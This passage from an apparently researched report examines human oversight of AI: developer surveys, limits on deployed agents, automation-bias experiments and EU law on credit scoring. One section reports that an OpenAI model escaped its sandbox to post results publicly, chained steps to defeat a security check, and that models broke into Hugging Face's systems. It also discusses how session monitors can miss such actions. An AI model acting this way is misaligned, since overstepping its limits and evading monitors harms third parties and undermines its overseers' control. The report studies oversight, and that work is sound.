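Of the answers the team could code, 104 (59%) raised at least one of the three. That is about half of all respondents, since another 28 gave no answer that could be coded.

These conditions reduce the need to approve each step. If an agent can't reach the customer database, nobody has to check its commands for ones that might affect it. A log lets a developer notice a mistake later, and a checkpoint means there may still be time to correct it. P149 wanted to decide exactly what an agent could access, change, delete or deploy "without having to supervise every action". P149 was asking for more autonomy within firmer limits, which doesn't fit neatly on a scale from close supervision to independence.

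Each condition has a gap that the others have to cover. An agent that can only edit files in one folder can still write bad code there. A log is useful only if somebody reads it, and 20% of respondents said they logged or audited agent actions. A checkpoint can restore a deleted file, but it can't make a leaked password secret again. A system's decisions about people are even harder to reverse. For example, an applicant may already have lost the house by the time a bank withdraws a mistaken loan refusal.

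The wording of the question also affected the answers. The survey asked developers for the one thing they would fix or add. Among the 90 people who answered both questions, 32% mentioned limits when asked about autonomy, but only 12% did when asked for a single improvement. Requests for reliability hardly changed (64% and 61%). Developers may think of reliability as something any tool should have, and of limits as a condition for letting it work unsupervised. But the question about a single improvement gave them less room to mention limits in addition to reliability.

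### Moving checks into automatic rules

In the same survey, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the code agents produce. Some teams are responding by handing part of the review to ordinary software. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed five practitioners about how they supervise AI-written code. One, a software architect (P1), estimated that reviewing an implementation by hand took "three to four times as long" as generating it.

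Teams have long used linters, programs that scan code for violations of fixed rules, along with tests that run automatically whenever somebody submits a change. P1 and P2 had extended these tools to catch four kinds of problem:

- code that departs from the system's intended architecture
- duplicated code
- misuse of dependencies, the packages or components that the code relies on
- departures from the organisation's own rules for writing software

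In P2's and P4's teams, breaking a linting rule stops the software from building, so a reviewer can't approve the code by mistake. P4 said, "If a rule is relevant, it must be enforced through linting." When reviewers keep making the same comment, the team writes a rule to catch that mistake, so reviewers no longer have to look for it.

The practitioners also tried to prevent errors before the AI wrote anything. P1 estimated that two thirds of the time went into refining the specification. In a related survey, 13 of 50 people kept a file of instructions for the agent to read. But an agent may ignore such a file, or the file may be out of date. A linter checks the finished code either way. According to Stolze and Strässle, the same convention typically appears in both the file and the linter's rules, so the linter catches violations that the file failed to prevent.

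People still judged whether a design made sense, suited its context and would be maintainable in five years. P5 described code that was "functionally correct, but nobody understands why", which can pass every automatic test. P2 could not change parts of one system because he could no longer work out why they were there. On another project, AI-written changes piled up for months without enough review, and the team had to scrap and rebuild a substantial feature.

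P4 didn't think a person had to understand every line, as long as someone could use logs and diagrams to work out what the system was doing when necessary. P1 thought it depended on the stakes. Nobody may need to understand the code of a short-lived prototype, but someone must understand every statement in a database migration. By that standard, approving code without fully understanding it is sometimes reasonable, and the survey of agent users can't show how often its respondents did so when the stakes were too high.

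Five interviews can show that teams have made these changes, but not that the changes reduce errors. One researcher coded all the interviews. P4, who explained the approach most clearly, also co-wrote the paper, though he joined after the coding scheme was final. P1 warned that his team's methods depended on a modern, consistent codebase and would probably not work on an old system full of exceptions.

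The new rules also apply only to the code an agent submits. An agent could read a password file, send its contents to an outside service and then submit code that passes every check. Preventing that requires limits on what the agent can do while it works.

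## Limits that builders set on deployed AI agents

The team that builds an agent decides what the agent can access and when it has to stop for a person. These decisions are better evidence of developers' attitudes than remarks about an imaginary loan system, because every limit means that the agent does less and that somebody has to be available when it stops.

### How far agents go before they stop

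For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 agent builders between April and November 2025. Their main survey results cover 86 systems that already had real users, either in full production or in a pilot. The interviewed teams had built agents that prepare insurance approvals for clinicians, handle personnel matters or diagnose failures in computer systems. Every survey question was optional, so some results are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

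Of the 60 people who said how many steps their agent could take before it needed input from its user, 68% said ten or fewer and 47% said four or fewer. In the interviews, 16 of the 20 teams had laid out the agent's sequence of tasks in advance. The insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. It works out how to do each task but can't change its overall objectives. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and that agent ran in a sandbox isolated from live systems.

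The 68% figure is weaker evidence of oversight than it seems, because "input" includes new instructions and answers to questions as well as approval. An assistant that looks up two documents, replies and waits for the next question would count as stopping after four steps or fewer, even though nobody has checked anything. The number of steps is also a poor measure of risk, since an agent can delete a database in one step or read a hundred files harmlessly.

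Pan and colleagues found that agents could take more steps when the sample also included prototypes and research systems. They conclude that teams deliberately restrict autonomy to make agents reliable enough for real users. That may be right, but the survey compared different systems at one time and didn't follow any from prototype to release, so cautious designs may instead be more likely to be released.

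The interviewed teams also described restrictions on what an agent can touch:

| Restriction | Teams | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | 6 | One agent writes bug reports and proposes a plan, and engineers carry it out |
| Sandbox or simulation | 3 | One agent changes code in a copy of the system, and the changes go live only after software has checked them |
| Intermediate layer | 1 | The agent works through special tools that hide the details of the live system |
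| User's own permissions | 1 | The agent may open only what the person using it may open |

Only the first of these necessarily leaves the action to a person. The last one was hard to enforce, and the team that used it said agents could get around the permissions when tools and documents had conflicting settings.

### How teams check the output

Thirty-one people said which methods gave them confidence in their agent's output. Human checking was the most common (74%), followed by a language model acting as a judge (52%) and fixed rules (42%). Pan and colleagues write in their abstract that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation", but respondents could choose several methods and weren't asked in this question which one mattered most. The human category also included red teaming, in which testers try to make the system fail, and ratings from crowds of reviewers. Both can improve an agent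 without anyone checking a particular output before it takes effect.

The interviews are clearer about human validation. Teams described agents that suggest actions for experts to approve. Two teams, including the one with the insurance agent, used selective review. A language model scored its confidence in each response, experts reviewed those with low scores, and the team also checked a random sample of the rest.

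That sample lets people check confident responses, whereas the ballot developer's proposal might have shown checkers only the readings the model was unsure of. If 200 of 10,000 confident responses were wrong, a 5% sample would contain about ten of the errors. That would be enough to show the team that it has a problem, but the other 190 would still reach users.

### Reliability, accountability and cost

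Interviewed teams limited the number of steps an agent could take because of the complexity of the problem, the unpredictability of the agent's planning, and delay. Some teams set the limit mainly to keep the agent fast, a reason unrelated to oversight.

The survey's explanation of step limits leaves out accountability because respondents could not choose it as a reason. The possible answers were problem complexity, unpredictable planning, preset limits and "I do not know". For example, a builder who makes an agent stop because a nurse is accountable for the claim could not have given that reason.

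Pan and colleagues also asked people to rank five kinds of challenge. Of the 29 who did, 38% put core technical performance first and 17% chose compliance and user trust. Only one person chose transparency and governance, the category that included accountability. However, the problem builders find hardest may not be the reason they limit an agent. A team whose experts approve every action may find accountability easy because the approval already settles who is responsible. Core technical performance also covers speed and computing resources, so some of the 38% may not have been worried about errors.

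In five of the interview cases, agents were hard to connect to older systems with their own security and compliance requirements, which limited what the agents could do or where teams could use them. Agents serving outside customers had particularly tight workflows, with mandatory approval at critical steps, because mistakes could damage trust and lose money.

Human approval also slows agents down, which works against the main reason for using them. Among people with deployed systems, 80% wanted higher productivity, while only 12% gave reducing risk as a goal. But two thirds of respondents could wait minutes or longer for a result, and interviewed teams said that an agent taking minutes was still about ten times as fast as a person. Voice agents are an exception, because nobody can approve each sentence before the caller hears it.

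### Comparing what developers say with what they build

Most of the loan and admissions developers wanted a person involved in the decision, and many of the agent teams had built systems that involve one. But these were different people, and no study here follows the same developers from a stated preference to a finished product. The agent builders were also describing their own systems, and Pan and colleagues recruited partly through professional networks. They plan to audit deployed systems directly, which would be a stronger test because a team may not know how carefully its engineers read what they approve.

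Both groups worried about unpredictable behaviour, but the agent teams were more specific about who does the checking, naming engineers, nurses and other experts. They also relied less on the user's good intentions. Some students proposed a warning or a confirmation screen, whereas six of the agent teams did not let the agent change anything.

Pan and colleagues report little about the people affected by an agent's mistakes, such as a patient whose insurance approval is late. This may reflect the interview design more than the builders' attitudes, because the question of who suffers when a system fails was in the last group of topics, which interviewers covered only if they had time.

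### A long-running model at OpenAI

The agents in that study mostly stopped after a few steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods and how the company responded when that went wrong.

OpenAI had given some staff limited, monitored access to a newer model. Earlier models usually gave up when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around it. In one test, it was told to post results only on the company's internal chat, but it found a way out of its sandbox and posted them on a public website, as the task's public rules said to do. In another case, it took a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together defeated a security check.

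OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions and gave users a fuller view of what the model did. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether the model may continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

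This is a form of selective review applied to a session instead of a single output. It spares the user from approving thousands of harmless steps, but the user sees a problem only if the monitor detects it. The user, who decides whether to continue, also wants the task finished and may learn to dismiss alerts if many are false. OpenAI said its first version was deliberately conservative and that it was still reducing unnecessary interruptions.

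The pause is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to give up some use of a valuable model, at least for a while. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act, because the results the model had posted contained a new training method, and outsiders used it to set records before OpenAI could withdraw it. The account is OpenAI's own and doesn't include the number of failures before or after the changes.

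OpenAI soon disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing. Nolan doesn't say whether the new monitoring covered those tests. OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved and barred its researchers from using it.

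Governments were also imposing limits in 2026, so a restriction from that year doesn't necessarily reflect the company's own attitude. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its Claude models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. OpenAI delayed the full release of one of its models after officials examined the model's capabilities.

### Anthropic and fully autonomous weapons

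In February 2026, the Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, wanted the company to let the US military use its models "for any lawful purpose" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person in the loop.

Anthropic objected to surveillance on principle. DW quoted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as calling mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The company's objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. It said that partially autonomous weapons were vital to defending democracy and that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical. But it considered current AI systems "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, and it had offered to work with the government on improving them. Amodei also argued that without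 proper oversight such weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgment of trained soldiers.

Anthropic's position on weapons resembles that of the student who would let an admissions model work alone after a successful two-year trial. Both allow for removing the person if the system proves good enough. They also face a similar difficulty, since a weapon's test record may not show how it would behave in a battle unlike any of the tests. And if judgment means weighing whether an attack is justified, a weapon could recognise targets with few errors and still lack it.

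The government's published replies were about who should decide. Emil Michael, the undersecretary of war, called Amodei "a liar" with a "God complex" and accused him of wanting to control the military personally. The replies did not address the reliability argument, but they raised a real objection, that a private company was restricting what an elected government could lawfully do. Anthropic could reply that a supplier may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe. The government might accept that in general and still think the military is better placed to judge which weapons are safe enough.

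Anthropic risked its government contract by refusing. The administration threatened to cancel the contract, according to another Fortune article (2026), and DW reported that military officials had threatened to use Cold War-era legislation to force the company to comply. Anthropic may have expected to gain a reputation for caution with other customers and its own staff. Even so, a company that puts a government contract at risk gives stronger evidence of its position than a developer who recommends human validation in an interview.

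### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. The signatories feared that AI could advance too quickly for people to understand or control the results.

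*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, a CNN report (Gold, 2026), presented the letter as a call to slow down, but the signatories had asked only for the means to do so if necessary. They did not mention human validation of individual decisions. A signatory could be happy for software to refuse loans on its own, and someone who wants a loan officer to validate each refusal could see no need to control the pace of research.

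The signatories were also self-selected. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Andrew Trask's rough comparison of the number of signatures with the companies' staff numbers on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind. The staff numbers probably include people who don't develop AI, so the share among developers could be higher. The people who didn't sign may have disagreed, been afraid to sign or never seen the letter.

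Even the signatories differed about whether a slowdown was needed. In comments that Mowshowitz collected, Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether one would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan for it. His colleague Leo Gao believed that companies and countries had to coordinate a slowdown to survive.

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic could sign the letter with little defiance of their employers, since both companies supported it and Amodei signed it. Supporting it was also a smaller sacrifice for the companies than restricting themselves. The signatories said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and a rule for everyone would remove the competitive disadvantage of doing so. The letter is therefore weaker evidence than OpenAI's pause or Anthropic's refusal of what companies will give up.

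The signatories had a better reason for turning to the government than the ballot developers had for passing their problem to someone else, because no company can make its rivals slow down. But companies can do some of the preparation themselves. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter and added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved.

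## Whether human reviewers correct a model's errors

The loan developers who wanted someone to validate each decision, and the agent teams whose experts approve actions, expected the reviewer to catch mistakes. But a reviewer can also overturn decisions that the model got right. Whether review makes decisions more accurate depends on how often the model is wrong, what share of its errors the reviewer corrects, and what share of its correct decisions the reviewer overturns.

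### The break-even point

Suppose the bank's model makes 10,000 loan decisions and gets 500 of them (5%) wrong. An officer reviews them all, corrects 40% of the wrong ones and overturns 3% of the 9,500 right ones. The review removes 200 errors but adds 285, so the bank ends up with 585 wrong decisions, 85 more than without the review. These figures are invented, but an officer who leaves 97% of the right decisions alone would probably seem careful.

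Let e be the model's error rate, d the share of wrong decisions the officer corrects, and f the share of right decisions the officer overturns. After the review, the share of wrong decisions is e × (1 − d) + (1 − e) × f. This is lower than e only if

e × d > (1 − e) × f

If a model is wrong in 5% of cases and an officer wrongly changes 3% of its correct decisions, the officer adds errors in 2.85% of all cases (0.95 × 0.03). The officer would need to correct more than 57% of the model's errors to remove more errors than they add.

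The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. At a 5% error rate, the officer must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one, and at 1%, more than 99 times. An officer who overturned decisions at random would help only if the model was wrong more than half the time.

Counting errors this way treats them all as equally bad. Suppose, as before, that a repaid loan earns the bank 1,000 euros and a default costs it 9,000. If all the model's errors were approvals of loans that would default, and all the correct decisions the officer overturned were approvals of loans that would have been repaid, the review would save the bank 1.8 million euros and cost it 285,000. The bank would gain overall, but 285 people would be refused loans they would have repaid.

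### How many errors people catch

Automation bias lowers d. It leads to errors of commission, such as accepting a wrong refusal, and errors of omission, such as missing a forged payslip because the software didn't flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that the size of the bias varies with the task, the interface and people's accountability. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, notes that even the effect of time pressure is uncertain.

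In an early experiment, *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) asked 175 adults to tell similar animals apart and to judge which of two photographs showed more people. Some questions came with a real model's recommendation, and the researchers chose these questions so that half the recommendations were wrong. Without a recommendation, participants got 72% of the crowd questions right. When the model recommended the wrong photograph, their accuracy was 36 percentage points lower, so many people must have followed it to a wrong answer they would otherwise have avoided.

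Across both tasks, participants rejected 28.7% of the wrong recommendations and 9.5% of the right ones. A loan officer who rejected the bank's 10,000 decisions at these rates would raise the number of errors from 500 to about 1,260.

Participants caught more errors when something looked odd, such as a blurry photograph. People who watched videos explaining the model followed its advice more often, even when it was wrong. The 19 people who knew most about mathematics and machine learning resisted wrong recommendations better than most other groups. Developers who imagine checking the output themselves may therefore expect too much of the people who will check it. However, participants had little to lose from a wrong answer, since the researchers didn't pay them for correct ones.

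In a much newer experiment, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 untrained people on the errors of commercial face-recognition software (*Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition*). Each person saw 12 pairs of faces. Nine pairs showed different people whom an algorithm would match at some security setting, and three showed the same person. The reviewers never saw the algorithm's decision, so automation bias can't explain their mistakes.

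Reviewers caught about 91% of the false matches at the lowest security level and 79% at the highest. The share fell because a strict algorithm makes fewer false matches, but the pairs it still wrongly matches look more alike. The paper states at one point that detection fell by more than half, but in fact the share of missed errors more than doubled. Reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches.

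Applying the break-even condition to both experiments shows how often a model would have to be wrong before reviewers like these reduced the total number of errors:

| Task | Wrong outputs caught (d) | Right outputs rejected (f) | Review helps if the model's error rate exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar animals | 22% | 9% | 30% |
| Crowd sizes | 35% | 10% | 21% |
| Faces, lowest security | 91% | 33% | 27% |
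| Faces, highest security | 79% | 33% | 29% |

For faces, the error rate is the share of reported matches that are false. The animal model's error rate never exceeded 28% in its tests, so it would have done better without these people's help. The figures for faces are probably too pessimistic. Edakoth and colleagues deliberately picked true matches with low similarity scores and counted "I am not sure" as a rejection. Because most pairs showed different people, reviewers may also have got used to saying so. And a false match that leads to an arrest is much worse than a rejected true match that leads to a second passport check.

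### Recruiters and bankers with a biased adviser

Unlike those two experiments, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) used professionals. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany, and tested whether they would stop an AI from discriminating. The study began with 528 members of the public, who acted as applicants by adding up numbers for five minutes and deciding how much of a loan to pay back. The researchers trained models on the results.

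Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how well a chosen applicant had performed. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to decide alone, 474 to get advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 to get advice from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men. They warned the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

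The warning didn't make people more selective. They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and they chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time even when the gap in grades was wide. Professionals deciding alone had favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that participants often overruled the AI, which they call algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice. They found no automation bias. Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI than they did from their own choices, but they overruled it so often that they earned no more than people without one. Overruling the generic AI probably also reduced the effect of its bias toward men, compared with letting it decide alone, but some of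 that bias still affected their decisions.

The EU Policy Lab (2025), summarizing the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this, although it gave participants a reason to follow the biased advice. They earned money for picking good performers, and the generic AI was the more accurate of the two in the researchers' tests (92% against 85% for loans). Real employers may create the same conflict. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on when to overrule an AI.

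### People and models compared with the model alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to find out whether such findings are typical. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations.

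People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) in decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options. A bank needs the first comparison to judge whether software helps its officers, but a developer who wants to know whether an officer will improve the software's decisions has to compare the pair with the software alone.

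The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, adding them made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. On photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time, and the two together 90%.

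The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves over the machine. If so, the people best able to validate a loan model are those who barely need it. A bank that buys a model because it predicts defaults better than the bank's own officers is in the same position as the hotel-review team.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss when it included only studies from 2022 and 2023, a sign that results might be improving. But the loss reappeared in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which analyzed 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Almost none of these had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people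 or the AI (g = −0.35).

Only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that tested the AI alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the evidence. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The new analysis excludes simple predictive models, so the 2024 analysis is a better guide to loan scoring.

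Both analyses average over experiments that varied enormously. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks. An experienced loan officer may do better than a volunteer looking at birds, but the officer also has a queue of files, and nobody has shown that the benefit of experience outweighs the effect of the workload.

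### When reviewers do better

Reviewers are more likely to correct a model's errors when they have information the model lacks. In lending, examples include property that could serve as collateral and a sudden change in income because of parental benefits, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. Without such information, a loan officer may have little to add. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a default lies in the future, so a person deciding alone has no better access to the outcome than the model.

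The effort required to disagree with a model also affects whether reviewers correct it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check carbon emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Bonus pay for good performance had no consistent effect. A bank that asks officers to write a justification only when they overrule the model may likewise end up with fewer corrections and more accepted errors.

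In the same experiment, people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. However, complacency scores did not predict performance well in the experiment that Lee and See describe. A bank selecting reviewers would therefore learn more by testing candidates on cases with known errors than by giving them a questionnaire.

Checking also gets easier when the software cites its evidence. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant doesn't respond. With an assistant that cited the relevant passages, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they took over 25% less time. They made 62% fewer errors on one requirement, the balance of the debt when the lender wrote it off. The study compared them with unassisted people, so it doesn't show that they did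 better than the assistant would have alone.

The citations probably worked because they made it quick to check a particular claim. The videos in the 2020 experiment didn't work, probably because participants who had watched a description of the model still had to count the crowd. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research that fits this explanation, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with solving the problem from scratch.

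The same summary also recommends having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. This gives them their own opinion to compare with it, but they have to do the whole job themselves, so a bank would save little of its officers' time. Some people still change their minds. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an initial identification and then saw the AI's suggestion. Both groups switched to a wrong suggestion in fewer than 10% of cases.

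People may also learn when to trust a model if they find out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a re-analysis of the 2024 data, identifies this kind of feedback as promising. It may explain an unusually good result in *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022). More than 400 people played a game in which they drilled for oil, some with an AI's advice, and saw what each well yielded. Those who received advice relied on it roughly as much as its accuracy deserved. Loan officers wait years for such feedback, and they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid.

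A bank could also divide the work, for example by having the model estimate the default risk while the officer checks that the income on file is genuine. In the 2026 analysis, people and models together did better in experiments that divided the work between them in some way. Those experiments may have differed in other ways too, so the researchers treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis to test.

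### Green's argument against oversight policies

If reviewers often fail to correct errors, laws that require human review may do harm. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, bills and guidelines. Canada, for instance, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State allows agencies to use face recognition for high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

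Green's first objection is that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies ask of them. The second, which follows from the first, is that the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable without fixing them, because a government can point to the person who checks the algorithm instead of defending it. When a decision goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the employee who approved it, even if that employee had no say in choosing the software or setting its cut-off.

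The newer experiments mostly support the first objection, with the exceptions above, but they can't test the second, which is about how institutions behave. That would require evidence that agencies adopt worse algorithms, or examine them less closely, when the law requires a human reviewer. The participants who rated prison sentences for Ashoori and Weisz trusted the process hardly any more when a person had the final say, so human review may not easily reassure the public. But Green is concerned mainly with lawmakers, agencies and vendors, and some of the loan developers had already said that the bank's staff would be responsible for any problems.

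Green would keep human review, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. In the loan example, the bank would have to measure how often its officer corrects errors (40%) and overturns right decisions (3%) before advertising the officer as a safeguard.

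### Reasons for review besides accuracy

One reply to Green is that review makes a particular person answerable. *Better together* (2025), an article on the EU's AI Act, lists this among the ways oversight can serve fairness, along with reducing bias and error. An applicant can question an official, and a court can examine the official's actions. However, this helps only if the official can change the decision. If the official has thirty seconds per file and no authority to depart from the score, naming them would produce the blame-shifting that Green describes.

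Another reply concerns respect for the person, and Green acknowledges its force. He cites arguments that justice in an individual case requires human judgment when the decision involves ethics or context, and research in which people found it dehumanizing to be evaluated by an algorithm. Someone could accept that officers make slightly more mistakes than a model and still want an officer to consider their case. The disagreement is then about how many extra mistakes to accept in return. In the worked example, human review adds 85 wrong decisions in 10,000, and the people affected by them may not be the ones who wanted an officer to consider their case.

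This argument is also weaker when an officer approves decisions out of the applicant's sight, because the applicant never gets a hearing. An appeal gives applicants a hearing and some of the influence that decision subjects wanted in the interviews by Vereschak and colleagues, but it usually comes too late to count as human validation.

Appeals may improve accuracy too. With the officer's original rates of 40% and 3%, review reduces errors whenever more than about 7% of the cases are wrong (0.03 ÷ 0.43). Only 5% of all the bank's decisions are wrong, but the share could easily be higher among refusals that applicants contest, and their new evidence should help the officer recognise mistakes. The bank would still miss errors affecting people who don't know they can appeal or who assume the software was right.

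## Designing human review into a loan-scoring system

The bank might keep its loan officer and tell applicants that the model only gives a score and a person makes the decision. Some of the health-care developers described their tools in much the same way. This claim has legal consequences in the EU, where stricter rules apply when no person is really deciding.

### When a score counts as a decision

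Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A bank may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. When the bank relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let applicants obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. That intervention can come after the bank has sent the refusal, which makes it closer to an appeal than to human validation.

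The leading case is about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ, she asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

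In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. The court wanted to close a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender couldn't because it hadn't calculated it. The court also interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the applicant never invokes it.

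The result depends on the German court's finding that banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low, as a commentary on the constitutional law website Verfassungsblog (2023) points out. A score that lenders treat as one consideration among many might not count as a decision, and the CJEU didn't say how much weight would make it one.

The case involved an outside agency, so it doesn't settle what happens when a bank's own officer follows the bank's own model. Still, if officers nearly always agree with the model, the bank may struggle to show that the officers decide anything. The agreement rate alone is weak evidence of whether they do. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, an officer who corrects 40% of its wrong decisions and overturns 3% of its right ones, as in the earlier example, would agree with it about 95% of the time. To distinguish this officer from one who rarely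 opens a file, the bank needs records of what each officer read and did.

According to Sargeant and colleagues, UK lenders have been allowed to fully automate most credit decisions since the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, if they give applicants information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result. These duties apply only where there is "no meaningful human involvement". Parliament left the government to define that phrase, so lenders have a reason to add a token reviewer and claim that the duties don't apply.

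### What the AI Act will require

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition of one part of the EU's AI Act, sets out what the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do. The provider, the company that supplies the system, has to design it so that they can:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
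- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- stop it safely

Both systems the graduate students designed would be high-risk under the Act. The European Commission's *Essential Services* lists scores that only support a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage, as well as scores that an agency passes to another company. A bank therefore can't avoid Article 14 by calling its model decision support. The Commission also lists software that evaluates applications, transcripts and test scores to determine who is eligible for admission.

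These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for credit scoring and admissions, instead of August 2026. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that installs its model before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design could stay outside Article 14 for years.

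Article 14 does not set a minimum share of errors that the overseer must catch. A bank could give its officer training, a clear display and a working override button, but only thirty seconds to review each file. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the Act for concentrating on providers and neglecting the design and working conditions that cause people to over-rely on software. A bank that wants its officer to correct errors will have to do more than the Act requires.

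### Who reviews, and with what authority

The bank should start by specifying who will review the model's output and what they can change. One student's Model Card recommended "manual revision/monitoring/evaluation" without specifying either. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) define human intervention by the reviewer's competence and authority to change the output. For the 10,000-euro loan, this means an officer who understands lending and can approve an applicant the model would refuse, without asking a manager.

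Formal authority to overrule the model may not be enough if officers, like the professionals interviewed after the Commission's experiment, are unwilling to challenge their employer's guidelines. The bank could give them a short list of good grounds for overruling the model, such as a payslip that contradicts the income on file, a missed payment caused by the bank's own mistake, or collateral that the model doesn't consider. It should also state that a hunch about the applicant's neighbourhood is not one of them.

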